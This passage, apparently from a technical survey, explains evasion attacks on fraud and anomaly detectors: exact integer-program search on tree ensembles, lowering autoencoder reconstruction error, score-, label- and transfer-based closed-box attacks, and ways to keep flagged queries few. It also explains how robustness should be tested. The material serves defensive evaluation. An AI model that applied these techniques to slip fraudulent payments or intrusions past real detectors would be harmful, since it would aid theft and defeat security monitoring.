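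Dependencies between features can also make gradient attacks fail. On a botnet traffic dataset with 360 such dependencies, Simonetto and colleagues found that their improved gradient attack had no effect on any of five neural networks. A slower evolutionary search, which mutates candidate inputs and keeps the best, reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

### Exact search on tree ensembles

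Random forests and boosted trees, which do well in research on card fraud, have no useful gradient. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no comparisons until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. The total stays constant until a feature crosses one of the comparison values, and then it jumps.

Here is an invented ensemble of two trees that flags inputs with a total above 0:

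- Tree 1 gives −1 if *a* < 2, and otherwise +2.
- Tree 2 gives −2 if *a* < 1. Otherwise it gives −0.5 if *b* < 1 and +1.5 if not.

The input (3, 2) scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Changing *a* to 2.9 or 3.1 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged. Estimating the gradient from small trial changes fails for the same reason. Rajhans and Khawarev tried this on boosted trees that detect phishing addresses, and accuracy averaged over the budgets stayed at 98.0%. A random search that tried larger changes lowered it to 36.2%.

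The regular structure of trees allows a different approach. The comparisons divide all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes with a constant score in each, so the attacker needs only the nearest box with a score of 0 or less. The example has five:

| Box | Score | L0 distance from (3, 2) | L2 distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≥ 2, *b* ≥ 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* ≥ 2, *b* < 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
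| 1 ≤ *a* < 2, *b* ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 ≤ *a* < 2, *b* < 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| *a* < 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The last two boxes pass. An attacker who wants to alter the fewest features lowers *a* to just under 1, while one minimising L2 distance lowers *a* to just under 2 and *b* to just under 1.

An ensemble of hundreds of trees has far too many boxes to list. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve such programs. For the two trees, the translation works as follows:

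1. Each comparison gets a variable that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let *p*₁ stand for *a* < 1, *p*₂ for *a* < 2 and *p*₃ for *b* < 1. Any number below 1 is also below 2, so *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂.
2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Tree 1 has *l*₁ + *l*₂ = 1 and *l*₁ = *p*₂. Tree 2 has *l*₃ + *l*₄ + *l*₅ = 1, *l*₃ = *p*₁, *l*₄ ≤ *p*₃ and *l*₅ ≤ 1 − *p*₃.
3. The input must pass: −*l*₁ + 2*l*₂ − 2*l*₃ − 0.5*l*₄ + 1.5*l*₅ ≤ 0.
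4. The objective is the distance. For L0 it is *p*₂ + *p*₃, because *a* has changed if it is now below 2 and *b* has changed if it is now below 1. For squared L2 it is 3*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃.

If the solver finishes, it returns the smallest change that evades the classifier, or shows that evasion is impossible because no input satisfies the constraints. Gradient attacks on neural networks give no such guarantee. The attacker can also add the rules for valid records as constraints.

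The drawback is that the solver can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by showing that a fast method for evading every tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. In practice, the solver can handle many ensembles. It found the smallest evasive changes to 100 handwritten digits for a model of 1,000 boosted trees that distinguished 2s from 6s. This model and a random forest were the easiest to evade of the seven models compared, although both misclassified no more than 0.25% of unaltered test images. The comparison is somewhat biased against the tree models, because the attacks on the neural network and one of the other models were approximate and may have missed smaller changes.

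They then retrained the boosted trees on millions of altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The new model was the hardest of all to evade by changing a few pixels, but easier to evade than the original under L2 and L∞. So robustness under one distance measure doesn't guarantee robustness under another.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search faster. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, start from an input that already evades the model and move it towards the original, changing which leaf it reaches in one tree at a time. On a large digit classifier this took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program, but the changes were about twice as large as necessary. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that evasive inputs for the same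 ensemble tend to alter the same few features. Their method searches only those features first and runs the full search if that fails. This made exact and heuristic searches 7.7 times faster on average. Even so, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) warns that exact methods will fail on ensembles that are large enough.

Exact search can also show that a model is robust. Zaro ran the integer program on a random forest and a boosted ensemble that examine network traffic, allowing the attacker to change 42 of 82 features. For each model, at least 99.8% of the malicious records had no evasive version within a budget of 0.2, and at least 98.8% had none within 0.5. The digit classifiers seemed less robust, but there the attacker could change every pixel. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' comparisons use features outside the attacker's control, such as the victim's replies, though the study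 didn't test this. If so, a fraud detector that relies heavily on the customer's past payments might also be harder to evade.

### Lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error

An autoencoder has no fraud class for the attacker to avoid. If *x̂* is its reconstruction of the input *x*, the detector flags *x* when the average squared difference between the two exceeds a threshold θ. The attacker therefore tries to

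minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ + δᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

where *x̂* is now the reconstruction of the altered input. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, use this objective against detectors that monitor water networks. Every change alters both the input and its reconstruction, so the attacker can't simply copy the original reconstruction and expect an error of zero.

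For example, suppose *a* and *b* are usually equal, and a simple autoencoder compresses them to their average *m* and rebuilds the input as (*m*, *m*). The input (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), with an error of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. A detector that flags errors above 0.25 flags this input. An attacker who can't change the unusually large *a* can instead raise *b* to 2, so that it fits *a* better. The reconstruction is then (2.5, 2.5), the error is 0.25, and the input passes.

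This autoencoder also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, no matter how far that point is from its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) examines the same failure in linear and non-linear autoencoders, and notes that an evasion attack can target the regions where it occurs. The attacker only needs to preserve the relations between features that the autoencoder has learned, even if the input looks unusual.

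A neural autoencoder's reconstruction error has a gradient, so the methods for neural networks apply with the error in place of the score. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) uses projected gradient descent on images, lowering the error of anomalies to hide them and raising the error of normal images to cause false alarms. Erba and colleagues' open-box attacker has the whole model but doesn't use gradients. The attack finds the sensor reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and keeps a change if the error falls. It repeats this until the total error is below the threshold or the attempts run out. Erba and colleagues also built a closed-box attack, and they report that altering 4 of 82 sensor readings reduced the share of attacks detected from 0.68 to 0.12.

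Recent open-box work on anomaly detectors outside image recognition comes mostly from network security. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines an attack that converts a sequence of network packets into a greyscale image, lowers the anomaly score with a version of the fast gradient sign method restricted to part of the image, and converts the result back into packets. *ROAST* tests its defence against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

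Isolation forests have received less attention. Zaro included one but attacked it only as a closed box. Gradients don't help, because an isolation forest is also made of trees and its score is constant within each box. But the integer program should still work. Each leaf variable could be multiplied by the leaf's number of cuts instead of its prediction, and the attacker would look for the nearest box where the average number of cuts is high enough to pass.

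## Closed-box attacks: working from outputs or from a substitute model

Closed-box attackers can't compute a gradient from the model's parameters or read the comparison values out of a tree, so they must get similar information another way. If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from them. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search for the boundary between inputs that pass and inputs that don't. An attacker who can't query the model at all can attack a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the real one.

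### Estimating the gradient from scores

The three-feature detector from the open-box examples has the score *s* = 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* + 1.5*c* − 2.0 and flags anything above 0. Suppose the attacker sees this score but not the weights, and can still change only *a* and *b*. Three queries reveal both weights:

| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 2.70 | the starting score |
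| (2.1, 1, 1) | 2.82 | the weight of *a* is 0.12/0.1 = 1.2 |
| (2, 1.1, 1) | 2.78 | the weight of *b* is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 |

The attacker doesn't need the weight of *c* because *c* stays fixed. If the attacker also knows the threshold, the open-box arithmetic gives the same smallest L2 change as before, ending at (*a*, *b*) ≈ (0.44, −0.04). The attack takes *n* + 1 queries for a linear model with *n* controllable features.

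When the score is curved, the estimate holds only near the current point, and the attacker has to repeat it after every step. Mathematicians call methods of this kind "zeroth-order" because they use only the values of a function and not its derivatives. *ZOO* (2017), by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, applied them to neural networks that recognise images. The attack moves each feature a small distance *h* in both directions and takes

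∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*s*(*x* + *h*eᵢ) − *s*(*x* − *h*eᵢ)] / 2*h*

where eᵢ is 1 for feature *i* and 0 for all the others. This costs two queries per feature. One of the target networks takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 features, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

*ZOO* avoids this problem by updating one feature or a small batch at a time, starting with the pixels that seem most important. It minimises a version of the Carlini–Wagner objective that uses the logarithms of the output probabilities, because a network can give nearly all the probability to one class. The attack was about as effective as the original open-box attack but took longer to run.

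Later score-based attacks mostly look for better directions to test, as Suya and colleagues describe in their survey. The attacker changes many features at once in a random direction, rather than one, and measures the slope along it. In the example, raising *a* and *b* together by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, which reveals the sum of the two weights but not each weight. Averaging over many random directions approximates the gradient, and for an image the attacker needs far fewer directions than there are pixels. An attacker who controls 30 features of a fraud detector's input doesn't need this shortcut, because even at two queries per feature, the full gradient takes only 60 queries.

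#### Random search

Estimated gradients fail against tree ensembles because their scores change only in jumps. The attacker can instead try larger changes at random and keep those that lower the score. The two-tree ensemble from the open-box examples gives the input (3, 2) a score of 3.5. If a random trial lowers *a* to 1.9, the score drops to 0.5 and the attacker keeps the change. If a later trial lowers *b* to 0.9, the score drops to −1.5 and the input passes. The attacker never learns where the comparisons are, and many trials in between may fail to lower the score.

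Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a random-search attack on image classifiers. At each step it picks a square patch at random, changes its colours as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the result if the score improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Suya and colleagues rate efficient random searches as the best score-based attacks within a fixed budget, while gradient estimates do better at finding the smallest change to a neural network's input. Squares work on images because neighbouring pixels tend to matter together. The columns of a payment record are in no particular order, so a version for tabular data would have to change random groups of features.

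### Finding the boundary from labels

An attacker who sees only labels would learn almost nothing from the three queries in the table, because the detector flags all three. To make progress, the attacker also needs an input that passes. Suppose the attacker lowers *a* and *b* by the same amount *t*. At *t* = 0 the detector flags the input, and at *t* = 4 the score is −5.3 and the input passes. The boundary is somewhere between, and the attacker can find it by testing the midpoint and discarding the half that can't contain it:

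| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.3125 | 1.3438 | 1.3594 | 1.3516 | 1.3477 |
| Passes? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

After ten halvings, the boundary is known to lie between 1.3477 and 1.3516, an interval of length 4/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.004. The true value is 1.35, the smallest L∞ change from the open-box example. In general, narrowing an interval from length *G* to length η takes log₂(*G*/η) halvings, rounded up, so making the interval a thousand times shorter takes ten more queries.

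Halving finds the boundary along one line, and that line may be a poor choice. Reaching the boundary by lowering *b* alone would take a change of 3.375. Label-based attacks therefore alternate between locating the boundary and looking for a better direction. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) breaks several such attacks down into these steps.

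Boundary Attack, the first of these attacks, starts from an input that already passes, such as an unrelated photograph, and moves it gradually towards the input the attacker wants to disguise. At each step it tests random nearby points to see which side of the boundary they fall on, proposes a small random change of direction, and keeps the change only if the result still passes and is closer to the input being disguised. The original version needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

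HopSkipJump relies less on chance to choose its direction. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search. It then tests many random points around that point and averages their directions from it, reversing the direction of any point the detector flags. The average direction is roughly at right angles to the boundary, towards the passing side. The attack takes a step that way, halves the step until the input passes, and repeats the process from the new point.

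In the example, the attacker might test eight evenly spaced directions around the boundary point (0.65, −0.35), four of which pass. In the weighted average, *a* falls by about 2.4 for every 1 that *b* falls, while the correct ratio is 1.5. The estimated direction is therefore about 11 degrees off, even though the attacker has seen no scores. Testing more directions would bring the estimate closer.

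Debenedetti and colleagues ran both attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier until the median change had an L2 length of 10. Boundary Attack took a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump took 1,752. For L∞ changes, RayS took 328. RayS considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, and it improves them by reversing the direction of change for whole blocks of pixels.

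### How many queries evasion needs

Experiments can show that a particular attack needs 1,752 queries, but not whether a better attack could succeed with ten. Lowd and Meek turned this into a mathematical question in 2005. Their attacker starts with one flagged input and one passing input, can submit any other input, and wants the passing input closest to the one the attacker would prefer to send. They asked for which classifiers the attacker can always find that input with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

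For some classifiers, no such method exists. For example, a classifier might have 30 yes-or-no features and pass only two inputs, one that the attacker already knows and another that the attacker would prefer. Every other input gets the same rejection, so the attacker can only guess among more than a billion combinations.

Linear classifiers are much easier to attack. If the features are continuous, the attacker finds one that affects the label, then uses line searches to measure every other feature's weight relative to it. To get as close as desired to the lowest cost, the attacker only needs to change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. In the example, that is *a* if both features cost the same to change. If changing *a* costs twice as much as changing *b*, the ratios are 0.6 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, so the better choice is *b*.

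Yes-or-no features make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete. They still found a method that needs only polynomially many queries and makes at most twice as many changes as necessary. It starts from the passing input and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the input still passes.

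Lowd and Meek tested this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from a list of 1,000 or 23,000 words. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and one run took almost 6.5 million. The median number of words changed was at most 17% above the minimum needed to get past the filter. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label. Those runs made up 16.3% of the total for one filter and 27.6% for the other. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that using knowledge of spam would considerably reduce the number of queries.

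*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The simple autoencoder from the open-box examples, which replaces *a* and *b* with their average, qualifies because it passes every input whose two features differ by at most 1, and these inputs form a straight strip. Detectors that flag anything too far from a central point also qualify, but most neural networks and tree ensembles don't.

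When the flagged region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of the changes, the attacker only needs to test inputs that change one feature. All inputs up to a given cost form a diamond shape around the preferred input, and the corners, two per feature, differ from that input in only one feature. If the detector flags every corner, convexity means that it also flags everything inside the diamond. The attacker can therefore search for the smallest diamond with an unflagged corner by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. With 30 features and ten halvings, this takes at most 600 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that, in the worst case, no method can use fewer queries than there are features.

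The result depends on how the attacker measures cost. Under L2, the inputs up to a given cost form a sphere, which has no corners, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the passing region is the convex one, as with many simple anomaly detectors, a randomised method needs only polynomially many queries for any convex cost. None of these methods has to reconstruct the whole boundary, which can take far more queries than finding one good input.

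The proofs assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and that the classifier always gives the same answer. A bank that computes aggregated features and sets its threshold by the day's alert budget satisfies neither assumption. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the classifier is noisy or often retrained, when the attacker doesn't know the features, and when test queries are too expensive to make.

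### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the target can train a substitute model on similar data, run an open-box attack on it, and submit the result to the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, with an attacker who knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier. In one experiment, the target and the substitute distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, and each trained on 5,900 images, with no image in common.

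#### How often inputs transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between several types of model trained to recognise handwritten digits. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. Inputs built to fool one logistic regression, a simple linear model, also fooled the others more than 94% of the time. The rate between neural networks was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between decision trees, between nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the label of the most similar training example) and between support vector machines, another type of linear model.

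They then tested whether attacks transferred from one type of model to another. Decision trees were the easiest targets, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the inputs built against other models. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying between 1% and 38%. The comparison is uneven because the attack on trees changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did, so the images it produced were less likely to fool another model.

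Papernot and colleagues tentatively suggested that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers might resist transfer within their own type because they have no gradient, and that support vector machines might do so because their training keeps the boundary as far as possible from the examples. The first explanation doesn't fit well with how easily inputs built against other types of model transferred to trees. The lack of a gradient makes it harder to compute an attack on a tree but doesn't protect the tree from an attack computed on another model.

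#### Why they transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived three factors from a linear approximation of the target. If the attacker follows the substitute's gradient for an L2 distance ε, the fall in the target's score is approximately

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An open-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so φ is 0 and cos φ is 1. Two invented substitutes for the three-feature detector show the effect. The attacker again starts at a score of 2.7 and has an L2 budget of 2:

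| Weights of *a* and *b* that the attacker uses | cos φ | Score on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 (the target's own) | 1 | −0.18 | passes |
| 1 and 1 | 0.98 | −0.13 | passes |
| 0.3 and 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.57 | flagged |

The first substitute has the wrong weights but still works almost as well as the target for planning the attack. The second gives *b* too much weight, so the attacker makes most of the allowed change to the less useful feature.

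The length of the target's gradient depends only on the target. Training that penalises large weights tends to shorten the gradient, and in the digit experiment the models trained this way were harder to evade. Gradient lengths are comparable only between models of the same type, so a neural network with a shorter gradient than a support vector machine isn't necessarily safer.

The third factor is how much the substitute would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, an attack on it may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler substitutes usually worked better for this reason, and report that experiments on digits, faces and Android malware agreed with their analysis. This instability could also explain why attacks transfer poorly between decision trees, since trees trained on different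 samples can differ a lot.

For the same reason, attackers do better with inputs that pass by a wide margin. An input that barely passes the substitute will fail on the target if the target's boundary is slightly stricter at that point. Attackers who rely on transfer therefore usually use the whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change.

Later work has mostly built on this account. Many of the methods in Suya and colleagues' survey improve transfer by preventing the attack from fitting one substitute too closely. Some average gradients over several steps, some alter the input at random during the attack, and others attack several substitutes at once. Vassilev and colleagues add that, according to several papers, different models learn boundaries that partly coincide. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a deeper explanation in 2019. They argued that image classifiers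 rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, and that models trained on similar data pick up the same patterns. An attack on those patterns would work on all those models.

Later work gives less support to the claim that transfer is strong across machine learning in general. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ImageNet comparison, the success of attacks without queries varied widely. Suya and colleagues point out that most evaluations give each attack the same number of steps. Some attacks succeed considerably more often if every attack gets the same computing time instead.

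#### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

An attacker who can make some queries can use the target to label the substitute's training data. Papernot and colleagues tried this on digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, without knowing what type of model either company used. They had the target label 100 images and trained a first substitute on them. They then added a copy of each image, shifted slightly in a direction chosen from the substitute's gradient, and had the target label the copies. Three rounds of this doubling brought the total to 800 queries. Inputs built against a logistic regression trained this way fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89%. They later learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably made the attack on it more successful.

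An attack can work even if the substitute is an imperfect copy of the target. In separate tests on the researchers' own models, neural-network substitutes agreed with most types of target on roughly 77% to 83% of images, but with decision trees on only about 48%. Fraud detectors often consist of many trees, but the experiment used a single decision tree, so it isn't clear that a random forest would be as hard to copy.

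Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine substitutes and queries "hybrid". Some use queries to improve the substitute, as here. Others use the substitute to find a promising starting point for queries to the target, so an example that fails to fool the target can still be useful.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the attacker needs | Queries before the final input | Common reasons for failure |
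|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | numerical outputs | 3 in the example; 536,406 for one full gradient of a large image classifier | the system hides its scores, or the score is flat |
| Labels | yes-or-no answers and one input that passes | 10 in the example, along one line; a median of 1,752 for HopSkipJump on ImageNet | answers are late, inconsistent or expensive |
| Transfer | similar data and some idea of the features | none | the substitute's gradient points the wrong way |

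Scores give the most information per query, but operators of security systems have little reason to reveal them. Labels are easier to get. With labels, an attacker can check each candidate against the real model, so label-based attacks are more reliable than transfer attacks when the attacker can make enough queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker submits only one input to the target and can't tell beforehand whether it will work.

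Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent closed-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but they don't say for which tasks. The only paper they cite for this figure uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query using a statistical model of the answers so far. Research on such attacks deals mainly with image classifiers, so the figure is a poor guide to fraud detection. A bank's detector has far fewer features than an image, which should reduce the number of queries needed, but the attacker can't control many of those features, and the detector's answers are less clear.

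The size of the smallest possible change to an input also affects how well an attack works. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that accepted only ordinary image files, whose colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The RayS attack compares very small differences between directions, and rounding hid many of them. This is probably why the detector was much harder to evade than the laboratory models. Payment data have similar limits, since a feature such as the number of transfers in the last hour can change only in whole numbers.

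### When flagged queries cost more

Query counts treat every query alike. This makes sense for a service that charges a fixed fee per query, but a detector of fraud or forbidden images reacts to the inputs it flags. The account holder may lose the account, while a query that passes has no such consequence. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

*Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged)

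where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*(flagged) is the additional cost of a flagged one.

Five of the ten midpoint queries in the example were flagged, which is typical because each midpoint is about equally likely to fall on either side of the boundary. An attacker who wants to avoid flagged queries can start from the passing end and approach the boundary in steps of 0.004. Only the last query is flagged, but the search takes 679 queries. A compromise is to take steps of 0.125 until the first flagged query, return to the last input that passed, and continue from there in steps of 0.004.

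| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cheapest when a flagged query costs an extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 0 to 6 ordinary queries |
| Two sizes of step | 29 | 2 | 7 to 650 ordinary queries |
| Small steps only | 679 | 1 | more than 650 ordinary queries |

This is a version of a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor in order from the bottom, but a second egg allows skipping floors at first.

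The attacks in the literature weren't designed with such costs in mind. To mimic a security system on ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the image its original label:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (L2) | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS (L∞) | 328 | 244 (74%) |

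Score-based attacks can be even more conspicuous. They usually start from the input the attacker wants to disguise, so the detector flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. In the example, all three queries that revealed the weights scored above 2.

Replacing the halvings with small steps cut RayS's flagged queries by a little more than half but required two to three times as many queries in total. On the commercial image detector, the modified attack needed 79 flagged queries out of 311, compared with 172 out of 225 for the original. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook's rules suggest, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. HopSkipJump was harder to improve because it uses over 90% of its queries to test directions around the boundary, and about half of those are flagged whatever the attacker does. A modified version that estimates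 direction differently reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made hundreds of times more queries that passed.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that so many passing queries also have a cost. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million passing queries for every 100 flagged ones. On the social network X, 100 flagged posts might lose an attacker 10 accounts. The limit is 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account each time they reached it would need about 400 accounts for a million ordinary posts. Their own search divides the interval according to the ratio of the two query costs. This amounts to halving when the costs are equal and to searching in small steps when flagged queries are infinitely expensive. When flagged queries were a thousand times as expensive as passing ones, ordinary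 halving cost about 2.5 times as much as their method. They also reduce flagged queries in the direction tests by moving the test points slightly further into the passing region.

Even the improved attacks may be too easy to notice on a system that people monitor. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of evasion research, argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, and lists anomaly detection as one of the uses where this matters. Defenders can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, including queries that aren't flagged.

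In bank fraud, each passing query is a payment that adds to the customer's totals, so a long series of small steps could move the boundary while the attacker is looking for it. The formulas above leave out this effect. Halving takes fewer payments but risks more alerts, and the bank may block the account after a single alert.

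## How resistance to evasion is tested

To test how well a detector resists evasion, an evaluator plays the attacker, alters inputs that the detector catches, and counts how many of the altered versions pass. The count means little without a description of the attacker. A detector might catch 95% of payments from a thief who can change the amount by 1%, and none from a thief who can halve it. A sound test has five parts:

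1. a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability
2. one or more perturbation budgets
3. several attacks, including at least one that takes account of the detector's defences
4. the detector's performance on unaltered data, as a baseline
5. results for each combination of attacker, budget and attack

Researchers make such different choices on these points that, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it is routinely impossible to compare results from different papers.

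### The attacker and the budget

A thief wants a fraudulent payment to pass. Many attack algorithms try to cause any wrong answer, including making a genuine payment look fraudulent. An evaluator who counts both kinds of error overstates what a thief could achieve. Simonetto and colleagues avoid this by altering only records that an attacker would want to hide, such as risky loan applications, and that the model correctly classifies before the change.

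The attacker's assumed knowledge can change the result just as much. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examines a 2023 attack on an anomaly detector for improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who makes extra requests so that the improper one looks normal. With the complete access log, the attacker disguised the improper request 77% of the time and the extra requests 100% of the time. With about 30% of the log, the rates were 70% and 25%. Even 30% is a generous assumption, because it amounts to nearly 25,000 requests in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

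The perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input, needs a different justification for payments than for images. An altered photograph has to look like the original to a person, so researchers limit the change to what people can't see. A thief creates a fraudulent payment from scratch, and the "unaltered" version is only the payment the thief would most like to make. The budget should therefore reflect how much the thief is willing to give up, ideally measured in money, and which changes are possible.

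Simonetto and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that changes should still be hard to notice where staff check the model's decisions, and cite research on credit scoring done with a major bank. But they point out that nobody has compared the proposed measures of noticeability with human judgement, and they use L2 distance because it is well established. Their argument about staff checks applies better to loans, where an employee may read an application that the model has approved, than to payments, where investigators mostly see what the detector has flagged.

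Testing several budgets instead of one shows how quickly the detector gets worse as the budget grows. It also helps to check the attack by running it with an unlimited budget and control of every feature. An attacker with that much freedom could copy a genuine payment, so an attack that still fails is faulty.

### Several attacks and a baseline

Different attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 fraudulent payments past a detector, and a second gets 30 others past it. Tested against either attack alone, the detector appears to stop 70 of the payments, but an attacker who can try both on a copy of the model will get 60 past the detector. An evaluator should therefore count an input as evaded if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

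Simonetto and colleagues found that, across their datasets, their gradient attack succeeded on 477 records where two search attacks failed, and the better search attack succeeded on 953 records where the other two methods failed. They ran the fast gradient attack first and then the better, slower search only on the records where the gradient attack failed, which was up to five times faster than running the search on every record.

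An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. Suppose a bank notices that evasive payments tend to score just below the threshold, and adds a second check that stops any payment scoring between −0.5 and 0. The three-feature detector from the earlier examples gives the input (2, 1, 1) a score of 2.7, and lowering *a* and *b* by 1.35 each brings it to 0. The second check catches every payment altered this way, so it appears completely successful. But an attacker who knows about the check can lower both features by slightly more than 1.6, which takes the score below −0.5 and lets the payment through.

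Many published defences have failed in a similar way. Vassilev and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting evasive inputs, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed 13 defences by designing an attack for each. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* objects that this standard has become one-sided. Evaluators let the attacker query the model freely and judge the model apart from the system around it, so a defence has to be almost perfect to be worth publishing. The paper notes that all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either change the model or filter its inputs, and none relies on ordinary security measures such as monitoring. This is a good reason to test the whole system as well, but the adaptive test of the model is still worth running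 because it shows a bank how much it depends on its other protections.

Baseline performance matters because a useless detector can be very robust. A detector that flags every payment has an evasion rate of zero, and an attack can't lower the recall of one that already misses every fraud. The evaluator should therefore report recall and false alarms on unaltered data, then under attack. Vassilev and colleagues add that training a model to resist evasion usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so they suggest plotting accuracy against robustness. One defence is clearly better than another only if it improves one of these measures without worsening the other.

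### When gradients mislead

A gradient attack can fail even when an evasive input is close by, because the gradient gives it no usable direction. The three-feature detector can be made to show this with one change. Suppose the bank converts the score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with

*g* = 1/(1 + e^(−50*s*))

and flags a payment when *g* > 0.5. The detector's decisions stay the same, because *g* is above 0.5 exactly when *s* is above 0. But the gradient of *g* contains the factor *g*(1 − *g*), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ when *s* is 2.7. In ordinary computer arithmetic, *g* rounds to 1 and the factor becomes 0. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent then leave the input unchanged, and the test reports that nothing evades the detector.

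A closed-box attack that uses only labels doesn't need the gradient, so the halving search described under closed-box attacks still finds the boundary at a change of 1.35.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking or obfuscation. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* draws on work by Anish Athalye and colleagues, who found that most defences proposed at the time depended on gradient masking. The gradient may vanish, as here, or become too large to use. Randomness in the model can make it point in a different direction each time it is computed. A step that isn't smooth, such as rounding every amount to the nearest €100 before scoring, can also make the gradient unusable.

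An open-box attacker can also get around the rounding by keeping it when calculating the score but leaving it out when calculating the gradient, which then has the right direction. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences with this method, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

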